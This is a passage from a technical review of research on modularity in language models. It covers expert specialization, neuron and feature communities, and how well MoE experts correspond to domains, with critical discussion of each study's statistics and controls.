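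They also recorded which experts each task used. All eight tasks used expert 33 heavily. QQP and MNLI also used expert 19 heavily, but MRPC and RTE hardly used it. QQP and MRPC both test whether two texts mean the same thing, and MNLI and RTE both test whether one sentence follows from another. If experts specialized by type of task, both tasks in a pair should have used expert 19 heavily, or neither should have. Expert 19 may respond to the style of the text or to some other difference between the datasets.

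### Testing experts for functions

Part of the MoEfication team went on to test whether experts have recognizable functions. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, assembled 576 yes-or-no tests, which they call sub-functions:

- 529 semantic tests ask which of two senses a word has in a sentence.
- 39 knowledge tests, one for each type of relation, ask whether a statement of fact is true. The false statements are true ones with one of the two entities swapped for another.
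- Eight task tests come from GLUE, a standard collection of language tasks that includes sentiment and paraphrase.

For each test, Zhang and colleagues recorded a neuron's highest activation in each text and measured how well it separated the yes cases from the no cases. They used average precision, which is calculated by ranking the texts from highest to lowest activation, finding the share of yes cases among the texts down to and including each yes case, and averaging these shares. If four texts are ranked yes, no, yes, no, the shares are 1 and 2/3, and the average precision is 0.83. They also scored each neuron with the sign of its activation reversed and kept the higher score, so a useless neuron scores about 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

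The best neurons in trained models scored well above the best ones in untrained models, so training had created better predictors. For each test, Zhang and colleagues then took the top 1% of neurons in each encoder layer and checked which experts they belonged to. In T5, MoEfication produced 16 experts per layer. They compared T5 with Switch Transformer, a related model with 16 built-in experts in every second layer.

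For each expert, Zhang and colleagues counted how many of a test's neurons it contained, then added up the counts for all tests of one kind. They called the expert functional if a total that high had less than a 1 in 1,000 probability under random assignment, where each count would follow a hypergeometric distribution. They ran the same procedure on random groups of neurons, in both trained and untrained networks.

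| Share of experts that count as functional | Semantics | Knowledge | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5, MoEfication experts | 33.8% | 21.4% | 12.0% |
| T5, random groups | 25.2% | 6.1% | 0.7% |
| Untrained T5, random groups | 1.6% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Switch Transformer, built-in experts | 35.4% | 26.0% | 21.9% |
| Switch Transformer, random groups | 22.6% | 5.2% | 0.3% |
| Untrained Switch Transformer, random groups | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

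For semantics, the gap between MoEfication and random division is small, as dividing T5's neurons at random produces three-quarters as many functional experts. The gap for tasks is much more convincing, at 12.0% for MoEfication against 0.7% for random division.

Random groups do so well on semantics because the chance calculation assumes the 529 tests are independent, but many of them share the same top neurons. A random group that happens to get a few of these neurons has a high count on many tests at once. The large number of tests also means that an expert can pass with a small relative surplus. Suppose a layer has 3,072 neurons in 16 experts of 192. Zhang and colleagues don't give the width, but 3,072 is standard for the base size of T5. It also fits a later experiment in which they cut each layer into 96 experts, if those had MoEfication's usual 32 neurons. The top 1% is then about 31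 neurons per test, or 1.9 per expert by chance. Over 529 tests, that adds up to about 1,000 per expert, and an expert passes with roughly 10% more than that. With only eight task tests, an expert needs nearly twice the count expected by chance.

The degree of concentration is therefore more informative than the number of functional experts. T5's functional experts for tasks held an average of 3.28 times as many of a test's most predictive neurons as expected by chance. A typical one holds 6.3 of the 31 neurons instead of 1.9, or about a fifth of them in a sixteenth of the layer. Those 6.3 neurons make up only 3% of the expert. The concentration was lower for knowledge and semantics, at 2.7 and 2.0 times chance. Someone who ran only the functional experts could easily leave out most of the neurons that best predict a given task.

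Zhang and colleagues also applied the criterion to each test separately, which avoids adding up counts that are not independent. By this measure, 3.0% to 3.9% of T5's experts were functional for a given test, compared with 0.1% of random groups. This is now clearly above chance, but it amounts to about one expert per test in every two layers.

The T5 result is also partly circular. MoEfication groups neurons that behave alike, and neurons that behave alike will get similar scores on any test. Each test's neurons would therefore tend to end up in the same experts even if the layer had no natural boundaries. Switch Transformer avoids this problem because its designers divided the neurons into experts before training. Its functional experts were more common than T5's but less concentrated, at 1.5 to 1.6 times chance.

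### Disturbing the functional experts

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the model needs these experts, which prediction alone doesn't show. In T5, they divided each of the last four encoder layers into 96 experts and ranked the experts by how well their neurons predicted four tasks combined. They then added random noise to the neurons of the top-ranked experts. Disturbing 10% of the experts in those layers, or about 3% of all the experts, reduced average accuracy by nearly 30% and left the model close to guessing. When they disturbed more than 6%, noise in whole experts did more damage than the same amount of noise in individually top-ranked neurons. They take this as evidence that the neurons in an expert work together.

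The experiment shows that these experts matter, but it is not a double dissociation. Zhang and colleagues chose one group of experts for four tasks at once, and disturbing that group also harmed performance on five tasks not used to choose it. They did not look for a second group whose disturbance would harm other functions but spare these. The damage could therefore come from experts that nearly every input needs, like the ones that MoEfication's router chose over 80% of the time. Noise is also an awkward way to test necessity in a model where most neurons are silent at any moment, because it makes silent neurons send false signals to later layers, whereas removing them would not.

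They fine-tuned Switch Transformer on 128 examples per task, restricting which experts the router could choose in the last four layers. Average accuracy over seven tasks was 73.23 with all experts, 74.45 with only the functional experts, and 72.78 with an equal number of non-functional ones. Judging from the reported variation between eight runs (and taking 0.01 to mean one percentage point), the standard error of such a difference is about 0.4. So the 0.45-point drop without the functional experts could easily be noise, but the 1.22-point gain from using only them probably isn't. On two of the seven tasks, the model did better without the functional experts than with all experts.

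Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of each restriction only on the task that defined it, so this isn't a double dissociation either. They would also have to show that restricting the sentiment experts leaves paraphrase performance intact, and likewise for the paraphrase experts and sentiment. Fine-tuning also complicates the result, because the remaining experts could have learned whatever the missing ones had contributed.

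### When the groups settle

To see when this structure appears, Zhang and colleagues trained base-sized versions of both models from scratch for 200,000 steps and saved a copy every 5,000. The share of functional experts rose quickly and then stayed fairly level, although in Switch Transformer it fluctuated a lot around step 20,000.

They also ranked the experts by how well their neurons predicted each test and compared the rankings in successive copies using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. The correlation for experts reached 0.9 after about 15% of training, whereas the neuron rankings did not settle until about 75%. They conclude that a transformer first forms a coarse modular structure and then develops the functions of its individual neurons.

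That explanation may be right, but averaging would produce a similar pattern. An expert's score is the mean over nearly 200 neurons, so unrelated changes in single neurons largely cancel out and the ranking of experts settles sooner. Zhang and colleagues partly answered this objection by checking random groups of the same size, which settled later than the experts. But random groups all have nearly the same average score, so even small changes can reorder them. Groups of similar neurons differ more from each other, so their ranking should be steadier for that reason alone.

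The T5 groups also came from the final copy of the model, so the curve shows only that those groups already had stable rankings early in training. It does not show that dividing the model at 15% of training would have produced the same groups. Dividing an early copy and comparing its groups with the final ones would test this directly.

### What carries over to gated models

Dividing neurons into experts is easier in T5 than in current models because T5's inactive neurons output exactly zero. Most current models use gated layers, where a neuron's activation is Swish(x·gᵢ) multiplied by x·kᵢ, and gᵢ is a second set of input weights called the gate. Swish is a smooth function similar to ReLU, but it returns small negative numbers where ReLU returns zero. Hardly any neuron's activation is exactly zero, so skipping a neuron nearly always changes the output slightly.

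Zhang and colleagues encountered a milder version of the problem in their MoEfication work with BERT, whose activation function also lacks exact zeros. They replaced the function with ReLU and trained the model for another 400 steps, a small fraction of the original training. The converted BERT then needed 30% to 40% of its neurons to recover 97% of its performance. It needs less computation, but its experts may not describe the original model.

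*Configurable Foundation Models* (2024) tested whether small activations can be ignored in the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. Switching off the 70% of neurons with the smallest activations on each token barely affected predictions for seven kinds of text, including code, mathematics and translation. Ranking neurons instead by the size of the vector they add to the layer's output raised the share to 80%. So activity is sparse in practice even without exact zeros. But the test computes every neuron before choosing which to drop, and it drops them individually, so it provides no evidence that the active neurons form groups.

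The same study ranked neurons by average precision for each of the seven functions and switched off the top 5% for one function at a time. This usually impaired that function the most. However, switching off the general knowledge neurons in Llama also impaired all the other functions considerably, as did switching off the translation neurons in Mistral. *Configurable Foundation Models* tentatively attributes these wider effects to neurons that are active on most inputs, and leaves clustering the neurons to future work.

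Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ExpertWeaver*, did build such groups, after first setting aside the always-active neurons. They recorded gate activity on a few examples from each of several dozen tasks. For each neuron, they divided the standard deviation of its per-task average activity by the mean. A low ratio means the neuron is about equally active on all tasks, and a high ratio means it is active on only some. The first and last layers consisted mostly of neurons with low ratios, while the middle layers had many with high ratios.

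They built the experts and the router without any training. They cut each layer into 64 equal blocks and put the most active neurons in a shared expert that is always on. This expert took up between 20% and 70% of the layer, with a smaller share in layers that had more specialized neurons. They used balanced k-means to divide the remaining neurons according to their activity across the examples. For the router, they averaged the gate weights in each expert, much as Qiu and colleagues averaged key vectors.

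The table gives average scores on five benchmarks of knowledge and common sense. The middle row comes from a separate test in which Zhao and colleagues kept the half of the neurons with the largest gate values on each token, without grouping them.

| Neurons used for each token | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 72.8 | 75.2 |
| Half, chosen one by one | 68.2 | 72.9 |
| Three-quarters, chosen as whole experts | 60.4 | 67.0 |

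The models do considerably better with half of their neurons chosen singly than with three-quarters chosen in blocks. Llama lost 12.4 points with the blocks and 4.6 with the single neurons. Either the neurons that matter for a token are spread across too many experts, or the router often picks the wrong experts. Choosing experts by their actual activity, as in the T5 tests, would distinguish between these explanations, but Zhao and colleagues don't report such a test. Their method still did better than other methods that require no training. On Llama, an earlier conversion method called CMoE scored 57.2, and two methods that delete the same neurons for every input scored 48.2 and 45.8.

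T5-Large did much better, losing only 1.5 points without 80% of its neurons. The results aren't directly comparable, because the T5 models had been fine-tuned for a single task and had trained routers, while Llama and Qwen were tested on general benchmarks with an untrained router. Even so, the T5 results are a poor guide to how much of a current model one can switch off.

### What retraining buys

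Further training can restore some of the accuracy a model loses in conversion, but it takes a lot of computation. Zhao and colleagues divided Qwen2.5-7B into 64 experts, used 16 of them for each token, and trained the model on another 200 billion tokens. It then averaged 63.5 on eight benchmarks, compared with 72.5 for the original. The dense Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 65.2 using less than half as many parameters per token, although its developers had trained it on far more data. In a speed test, the converted model handled 21% more requests per second than the original on one type of GPU and 6% more on a newer type.

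Conversion looks better when the alternative is to train an MoE model from scratch. Zhao and colleagues also converted OLMo-7B and trained it on 200 billion tokens. Its average score of 58.9 matched what OLMoE, a model with built-in experts, had reached after 500 billion tokens. The comparison leaves out the original training of OLMo-7B, which is reasonable only if a trained model is already available.

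Retraining also makes the result harder to treat as evidence about the original model. OLMo's average score fell only from 60.8 to 58.9, but its MMLU score rose from 30.7 to 45.0 and its score on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, fell from 77.1 to 61.2. Retraining on 200 billion tokens evidently changed what the model could do, so the final experts may bear little resemblance to any groups of neurons that existed in the dense model.

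Testing whether the initial partition matters would require putting random groups of the trained neurons through the same retraining. Zhao and colleagues come close to this by comparing their starting point, over the first 20 billion tokens, with a random one and with that of LLaMA-MoE, an earlier conversion that also used 200 billion tokens of retraining. Their start gave the lowest training loss throughout. But they don't make clear whether the random start used random groups or random weights. If it used random weights, its higher loss shows only that starting from a trained model is better than starting from an untrained one. If random groups caught up during retraining, the experts' roles would come from the retraining and not from divisions already present in the dense model.

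## Groups of neurons and features found from joint activity

*MoEfication* and the methods that followed it split one layer at a time into experts of equal size. But a function may involve neurons in many layers, and some functions probably need far more neurons than others. So several teams have searched whole models for units that are active on the same inputs, or that matter for the same inputs, without choosing the functions in advance.

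### Sorting neurons and texts together

Researchers normally look for a model's mathematics neurons by collecting mathematical texts and seeing which neurons respond. This assumes that the model divides its work by the same subjects people use. In *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) avoided this assumption with their ULCMOD framework, which groups the neurons and the texts at the same time.

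Yu and colleagues ran 7,000 prompts through instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. For each model, they recorded the activity in a table with a row for every feed-forward neuron and a column for every prompt. Each entry was the neuron's average activation on the prompt, ignoring sign. They then rescaled each row to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so an entry of 2 means that the neuron's activity on that prompt was two standard deviations above its average across all prompts.

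A module in ULCMOD is a set of neurons paired with a set of prompts, and every neuron and every prompt belongs to exactly one module. The score of a division into K modules is ξ × B, where

- ξ is the average entry over all neuron-prompt pairs that share a module, and
- B is the harmonic mean of the module sizes, with size meaning the number of neurons times the number of prompts.

Maximizing ξ alone can produce one huge module and many tiny ones. The harmonic mean depends mostly on the smallest values, so B makes such divisions score badly.

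The search algorithm, Iterative Decoupling, starts from an ordinary clustering such as k-means. It keeps the prompts fixed and moves each neuron in turn to whichever module gives the highest score. Then it keeps the neurons fixed and does the same for the prompts. It repeats the two steps until a full round changes no assignments.

With ten modules in the 7-billion-parameter model, ξ was 0.70, so neurons were on average 0.7 standard deviations more active than usual on their own module's prompts. Independent random numbers in a table of this size could reach at most about 0.13, so the activity has real structure. But k-means reached 0.64, and most of ULCMOD's advantage in the combined score came from B, which k-means doesn't optimize. B was 35.9 million for ULCMOD and 20.6 million for k-means. Dividing the model's 530,432 feed-forward neurons into ten equal modules would give 37.1 million.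 ULCMOD's modules are therefore nearly equal in size, much like those in *MoEfication*, and ULCMOD's score would penalize a model whose functions really differ in size.

Yu and colleagues also trained a linear classifier to predict a prompt's category from the average activity of each of the K modules on that prompt. The seven categories included coding, mathematics and translation. On 1,400 new prompts, accuracy was 75% with ten modules and 71% with ten k-means clusters, compared with 14% for guessing. With 20 groups, the figures were 82% and 79%, so any reasonable grouping evidently preserves much of the information about a prompt's category.

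Yu and colleagues compared their method only with other clustering methods, not with random groups or an untrained network. They also kept only prompts that clearly fit one category, which removes the mixed cases that would blur the boundaries.

Some of the modules look sensible. In the 3-billion-parameter model, a programming module in the ten-way division splits into separate modules for debugging and systems software in the 20-way division. But a language model named the modules based on the prompts on which each was most active, and some names describe only the form of the text, such as short queries or languages other than English. Yu and colleagues did not ablate any modules, so their evidence supports only functional specialization.

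### Groups of weight matrices

Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, grouped whole weight matrices, which are much larger than neurons, and did test whether the groups were useful. Each layer has seven of these "modules", including the matrix that produces the attention queries. The study used Llama 2 with about 7 billion parameters and two related chat models.

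For each of 174 multiple-choice datasets, Bhandari and colleagues pruned the weights that mattered least for that dataset. They counted a matrix as important for the dataset if most of its weights survived and pruning changed the model's accuracy little. They used ChatGPT to list which of 53 skills, such as planning or working memory, each question required. Combining these lists with the importance of each matrix gave every matrix a score for every skill. The strength of the link between two matrices is the sum, over all skills, of the product of their scores. The researchers ran the Louvain community-detection algorithm 100 times on the resulting graph and merged the results into a single set of communities.

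Like *MoEfication*'s co-activation score, this formula does not correct for chance. The resulting communities had statistically distinct mixes of skills, but most matrices were also well connected to communities other than their own. When Bhandari and colleagues grouped the skills by the matrices each skill relied on, the groups did not match standard categories such as memory or social cognition. Agreement ranged from about −0.05 to 0.08, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match.

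They then matched datasets to the communities with the most similar skill profiles and fine-tuned only the matching community. Although the matching communities' weights changed the most, accuracy was no better than after training a random set of the same size, and training all the matrices worked best. If a community has the function its profile suggests, training it should have helped more than training other matrices.

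The comparison was demanding because each random set replaced the community's matrices with matrices of the same type only one or two layers away, which may have similar functions. The validation sets also had only 100 questions, so the standard error was about five percentage points when accuracy was near 50%. A small advantage could have gone unnoticed. Even so, the experiment gives no reason to treat these communities as units for training.

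### Features that fire on the same tokens

Superposition can mean that a neuron doesn't fit into just one group, so some researchers group features instead. These features come from sparse autoencoders, which express a model's internal vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. A transcoder uses the same kind of dictionary to predict a feed-forward layer's output from its input, so its features describe what the layer computes.

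Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, worked mainly with Google's Gemma 2 2B and autoencoders with 16,384 features per layer. They gave the model short prompts that combine a concept with a relation, such as China with "capital city". They kept the five most active features at each token in each layer, and linked two features in neighbouring layers if their activations across the prompt's tokens correlated above 0.9. After dropping features that fire on more than 1% of ordinary text, they treated each connected piece of the remaining graph as a candidate component.

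Ablating the China component changed the model's top answer for China's capital from Beijing to Madrid. Ablating the capital-city component made it produce vague continuations such as "the". Deng and colleagues then tried to steer the model by ablating the components for the prompt's concept or relation and amplifying those for a different one. When they ablated "China" and "capital" and amplified "Nigeria" and "currency", the model answered a question about China's capital with "Naira". The table shows how often steering produced the intended answer.

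| Task | New concept | New relation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about countries | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Translating words | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Transforming verbs (past tense, antonym and so on) | 48% | 23% | 19% |

Groups of features worked better than single features. When Deng and colleagues used only the most influential feature from each country or fact component, the success rates in the first row fell to 83%, 83% and 75%. In the larger Gemma 2 9B, full components reached 93%, 97% and 92%.

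Removing components was also fairly selective. Ablating the country components left accuracy at 100% on unrelated country questions and verb questions, and at 93% on word translation. Ablating the translation components left accuracy at 100% on countries and verbs but reduced it to 83% on other translations. Together with the damage to the targeted answers, these results come close to a double dissociation between country facts and translation. Ablating the verb components was not selective, as it reduced accuracy to between 63% and 73% on all three tasks.

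These results are limited because Deng and colleagues chose the final components by hand, partly based on ablation results, and did not compare them with random sets of features of the same size. The correlation threshold is also easy to pass in a short prompt. If "China" occurs once and two features fire only on that token, their correlation is exactly 1, whether or not one influences the other. The residual stream carries information forward from layer to layer, so features in neighbouring layers may represent the same content. A component may therefore be closer to a list of the places where the model represents China than to a mechanism that uses that information. Such a list is useful for steering, but it covers only one concept, and a domain like geography or law would contain thousands.

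In *The Connectome of a Large Language Model* (ICML 2026), Deng and Jin studied the overall shape of such networks. They used transcoders for the Gemma 3 models with 270 million and 1 billion parameters, taken from Google DeepMind's public collection *Gemma Scope 2* (2025). For each layer, they built a network of 16,384 features, linked by their joint activity over a million tokens of educational web text.

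Both models had four properties that neuroscientists report in the cortex, at similar values. Features formed communities, a few hubs had very many links, and most features were only a few links apart despite dense local clusters. The fourth property was a mismatch between structural and functional connections. Deng and Jin suggest that next-token prediction pushes models towards a brain-like organization.

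The resemblance is weak evidence that the communities are usable parts. Text has topics, so features that track topics will form communities in any co-activation network. *A Path Already Walked* (2026) cautions that measures borrowed from neuroscience are useful for transformers only after a researcher specifies the graph and the null model. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the modularity of its attention-head graphs as supporting evidence only, because the result depends on how one builds the graph.

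### Neurons that matter for the same predictions

The most thorough search so far replaces activity with influence. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, studied Llama-3.1-8B on ten million prompts, mostly from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematics pages. For the last token of each prompt, they scored every neuron by

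|activation × gradient|

where the gradient is the rate at which the log-probability of the model's preferred next token changes with the neuron's activation. A neuron that fires strongly but has no effect on the prediction has a gradient near zero and gets a low score.

Shilov and colleagues kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer and counted how often each pair appeared together. They kept a link between two neurons if this count was at least eight standard deviations above the count expected by chance from how often each neuron appeared.

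Shilov and colleagues divided the graph with Leiden, a successor to Louvain, using an objective that subtracts a fixed penalty for every pair of neurons placed in the same group. A higher penalty gives smaller groups. The penalty doesn't depend on the size of the whole graph, so small groups don't get absorbed into larger ones, which can happen when an algorithm maximizes Q. They pooled the results from six penalty settings, set aside 17 neurons that were important on more than a fifth of prompts, and kept groups of up to 128 neurons.

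They tested each community on new prompts by switching off neurons at the last token and measuring how far the next-token probabilities moved. Their measure, KL divergence, is 0 when nothing changes. A community explained a prompt, within some set of layers, if it passed three tests:

- Removing the community changed the prediction substantially (a divergence of at least 0.7).
- Removing all the feed-forward neurons in those layers, apart from the always-important ones, also changed it substantially. Otherwise keeping the community could hardly fail to preserve the prediction.
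- Removing everything in those layers except the community and the always-important neurons left the prediction nearly intact (a divergence of at most 0.2).

The third test is whether the neurons are sufficient for the behavior, which most ablation studies don't check. One community of six neurons, in six layers, makes the model choose a word starting with a vowel after "an". On 8,000 random prompts ending in "an", removing the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99. Keeping only these six and four always-important neurons, out of the 86,016 in those layers, gave a median divergence of just 0.053.

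The six neurons are mostly redundant. Removing any one of them has little effect on prompts the community explains, although one neuron alone can produce most of the community's effect. But in a community that copies names from earlier in the text, removing one particular neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. Other communities complete phrases such as "each other", close parentheses, choose between "is" and "are" after "there", or add and multiply numbers. The addition community has eight neurons in two layers.

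At least one community explained at least one layer's contribution on 10.3% of new prompts. The share fell to 8.7% when a single community had to explain four or more layers together, and to 3.3% for twelve or more. These are shares of prompts. A share of behaviours can't be calculated without a full list of a model's behaviours, which nobody has. To estimate chance, Shilov and colleagues swapped neurons between communities within each layer, which preserved the communities' sizes and layers. The shuffled communities covered about 3% of prompts, and the real ones covered roughly three times as many.

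The communities don't seem to correspond closely to domains. When a language model classified 5,281 of them by function, 42% completed common phrases and 20% suppressed particular words. Only 9% promoted the vocabulary of a topic, such as football or abstract algebra, and these accounted for 3% of the prompts that the classified communities explained, or less than 0.2% of all prompts. Some labels may be wrong, but they would have to be very wrong for these communities to be modules for law or code.

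During these tests, the attention heads and all the other feed-forward layers keep working normally, as do the tested layers at every earlier token, so explaining a prompt in this sense is far from running the model on a small group of neurons. Shilov and colleagues tested each community only on prompts where at least one of its neurons had a high score, so the results don't show how much removing it would harm the model on other prompts. The true share of prompts that small groups could explain may be higher than 10.3%, because the method could miss communities that work across several tokens and assigns each neuron to only one community at a given setting, although a neuron may serve several functions.

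### Why firing together is weak evidence

Units can be active together just because of how topics are distributed in the text. Suppose that 2% of passages are legal, and that Latin phrases appear in 60% of those and 1% of the others. A neuron that responds to law and a neuron that responds to Latin would both fire in 1.2% of passages, about 28 times the rate expected from their separate frequencies. Any method in this section that relies on activity would link them strongly, even if neither affected the other and no prediction depended on both. A chance correction like the one Shilov and colleagues used would not remove the link, because law and Latin do occur together in this corpus more often than chance would predict. The link would weaken on a corpus whose legal passages contained less Latin.

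Weights offer a partial check. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) groups autoencoder features into "parcels" and measures the connection between two parcels from the directions their features write to and read from. This measure is similar to Wang's score for attention heads, and both show only possible influence.

Shilov and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on whether a model uses the groups found from joint activity. In a smaller experiment with one million prompts, they changed how they scored the neurons but kept the causal tests the same.

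| How neurons were chosen for the graph | Prompts explained |
|---|---|
| Activation × gradient | 9.9% |
| Gradient only | 6.3% |
| Activation only (three versions) | 2.5% to 2.7% |
| Shuffled communities from the first row | 2.9% |

Communities based on activation alone did no better than shuffled ones. This is a serious problem for methods like ULCMOD, which rely on activity and include no causal test. ULCMOD is designed to produce groups with high internal activity, so finding such groups is not evidence that the model uses them.

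The comparison is complicated because the shuffled communities consist of neurons already identified as influential using the gradient, while the activation-only communities consist of the most active neurons. The activation-only method may fail because it starts with the wrong neurons, and co-activation might still group the right ones correctly. Selecting neurons by activation × gradient and then grouping them by co-activation alone would show whether the selection or the grouping causes the failure.

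## What the experts in mixture-of-experts models specialize in

The experts in an MoE model are obvious candidates for parts that people could study or run separately. How useful that would be depends on what the experts do. Researchers have proposed four accounts:

- Experts follow domains, so one mostly handles code and another mostly handles law.
- Experts follow token identity or syntax. One might process commas and another forms of "to be", whatever the text is about.
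- Experts perform narrow operations, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a language for typesetting mathematics.
- Each expert covers a scattered set of small topics that have little in common.

Only the first would let someone assemble a law model simply by picking out the legal experts.

### Why the early studies disagreed

In 2024, the teams behind three open MoE models came to different conclusions about what experts specialize in. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) quotes the Mixtral team, who were surprised to find no obvious link between topics and experts. The OpenMoE team tied routing mainly to token identity, while the OLMoE team reported clear preferences for particular domains. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) describes a continuing debate along these lines.

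These findings could all be right, because whether an expert appears specialized depends on what one counts. Suppose an expert processes 12.5% of all tokens but 20% of legal tokens, clearly a disproportionate share. If only 2% of the text is legal, legal tokens still make up just 3.2% of the tokens it processes, and someone reading a random sample of those tokens would see no sign that it specializes in law.

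An expert's preference for a domain can also come from the domain's vocabulary. If an expert processes the word "plaintiff" wherever it occurs, it will receive more legal text than other text, even if the subject has no effect on routing. To separate the two explanations, one has to compare how the same token is routed in different domains.

Mixtral also has fewer experts per layer than OLMoE (eight versus 64), so each Mixtral expert has to handle a wider range of inputs.

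### The standing committee

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Illusion of Specialization* that domain specialization is much rarer than people assume, because the same few experts receive most of the routing weight in every domain. They studied OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B on MMLU, merging its 57 subjects into nine domains. For each domain and layer, they averaged the weight the router gave each expert and took the top k, where k is the number of experts the router selects per token. OLMoE selects eight of 64, Qwen3 eight of 128, and DeepSeek six of 64, plus two others that are always on.

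The average Jaccard overlap between two domains was about 0.87 in all three models. Two sets of eight experts with that overlap share about 7.4 experts. Two random sets of eight from OLMoE's 64 experts would share one on average.

To be considered for a layer's "standing committee", an expert had to be in the top k for more than 80% of the domains, or at least eight of the nine. Wang and colleagues then dropped any candidate that another candidate beat on both average rank and consistency of rank across domains. The committees had one to five members and received up to 70.5% of a layer's routing weight.

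Some of the overlap results from comparing only the most-used experts. Suppose the router gives the same eight experts 6% of the weight each in every domain. In legal text, the other 52% goes to 13 experts with 4% each, and in code it goes to 13 different ones. The two top-eight sets are identical, so their Jaccard overlap is 1, yet more than half of the weight in each domain goes to experts that the other doesn't use. There is reason to think such differences exist in the real models, because Wang and colleagues include a domain in the committee analysis only if its routing patterns form a distinct cluster, which would be impossible if routing were the same in every domain.

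The committees are also small partly because of how they are selected. At most nine experts can rank in the top eight for eight of the nine domains. The final selection would keep about three of those nine even if average rank and variability were unrelated. It is therefore unsurprising that the committees stay small when the number of experts doubles from 64 to 128.

Wang and colleagues also recorded routing only at the last token of each prompt. Multiple-choice prompts often end with the same words, such as "Answer:", so the router may have been processing the same token in every domain. The weights fit this explanation. In layer 19 of DeepSeek, the four committee members received 70.5% of the weight. If the router had sent every question to the same six experts in equal shares, any four of them would have received 67%.

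Wang and colleagues also looked for committees in DeepSeek on web text in ten languages, and again found small groups with large shares of the weight, but the members were mostly different. In the 14 layers for which they list both results, only eight of the 28 committee members on web text also belonged to the MMLU committee for the same layer. About one would be expected by chance, so some experts do seem to be heavily used whatever the text, but the membership of a standing committee should not change this much.

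Finally, Wang and colleagues blocked the committee in one layer of DeepSeek at a time. In the three layers they highlight, the share of MMLU questions answered correctly fell from 39% to between 3% and 12%, and the share with no answer rose from 3% to at least 36%. These experts are evidently important, although Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not block random or equally busy experts for comparison. Even with that control, the test could show only that domains share some important experts, and the other experts could still be specialists.

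### Narrow operations

For each of several hundred experts, Herbst and colleagues collected the 20 passages in which the expert contributed most to the residual stream, measured as the length of its output vector times the weight the router gave it. A language model summarized these passages in a one-sentence label. A second model then read 20 new passages, ten from that expert and ten from other experts in the same layer, and judged which ones fitted the label.

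Most labels had an F1 score above 0.8. F1 combines precision (the share of passages marked as fitting that came from the expert) with recall (the share of the expert's passages that were marked as fitting). With ten passages from the expert and ten others, marking every passage as fitting would score 0.67, so 0.8 is good but less impressive than it looks.

The labels tend to describe narrow specialties. One OLMoE expert in a late layer closes LaTeX brackets, and one in an early layer completes chemical names after fragments such as "-amine". An expert in Qwen3 responds to text about the administrative geography of Iran. A few experts come closer to covering a whole domain, such as an OLMoE expert for patents and legal citations.

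To check the labels, Herbst and colleagues took 30 OLMoE experts and wrote 20 new sentences for each, in which the expert should promote a particular next word. In most cases, the expert was among the eight in its layer that contributed most to the word. On sentences written for other experts, the router skipped it 80% of the time. The 80% figure is weak evidence because OLMoE uses eight of 64 experts per token, so the router skips an average expert 87.5% of the time anyway.

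Herbst and colleagues also scored specialization without labels. They grouped the tokens of OLMoE's vocabulary into 10 to 5,000 clusters of similar tokens and compared each expert's distribution over the clusters with the average for its layer. The score is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two distributions match and 1 when they don't overlap. They computed it both for the tokens an expert receives (routing specialization) and for the tokens its output promotes (functional specialization).

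In OLMoE, routing specialization rose in the early layers and rose again, more strongly, in the middle layers. Functional specialization increased sharply in the late layers, where it was much higher with 5,000 clusters than with ten. Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts in the late layers perform precise operations rather than represent broad domains.

Some of that gap is automatic, because splitting clusters into smaller ones can raise the divergence but cannot lower it. The low score with ten clusters is better evidence against broad specialists, but the clusters contain vocabulary, so a comma in a contract counts the same as a comma in a computer program. An expert that processed commas only in contracts would look like a punctuation expert, even though it specialized in both punctuation and law.

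### Scattered topics

Lasy and colleagues argue for the fourth account, which they call superposed specialization. A model handles far more small topics than it has experts, so each expert must take several. They argue that it helps to combine unrelated topics. Herbs and C++ rarely come up together, so one expert can learn to process both without much interference, just as two features that are seldom active together can share a neuron. The load-balancing term in training may also favor such combinations, since it discourages the router from sending a whole passage to one expert.

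They tested this on one late layer of OLMoE and one of gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model with 32 experts per layer. For each expert, they found the 20 sparse-autoencoder features that best predicted whether the router would choose it, and had a language model describe each feature. They grouped the descriptions by meaning into about 50 clusters and counted how many clusters each expert's features fell into. An expert devoted to one narrow domain would score 1, and one whose features were all unrelated could score 20.

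The average was 10.8 clusters in OLMoE and 11.3 in gpt-oss-20b. Lasy and colleagues take this as evidence that the topics are scattered, but assigning 20 features at random to 50 equal clusters would give about 16.6, so the features are noticeably more related than chance would predict. Drawing the 20 features at random from about 15 of the 50 clusters would give about 11. Both accounts therefore seem partly right.

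Two choices make the comparison harder to interpret. With 50 clusters, a medical expert could easily span several, such as anatomy, drugs and hospitals, so a score of 1 is too strict a test of domain specialization. Real clusters also differ in size, which lowers the number an expert would span by chance and makes experts look more coherent than they are. Shuffling the features among the experts would give a fairer baseline.

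Lasy and colleagues then had a language model write a description of each expert from its 45 most predictive features. Some descriptions combine topics as far apart as medical conditions and electronic components. The researchers tested each description on 15 passages that the expert helped process and 85 that it did not. Marking every passage as fitting the description would score only 0.26.

| Basis of the description | F1, gpt-oss-20b | F1, OLMoE |
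|---|---|---|
| Expert's most frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
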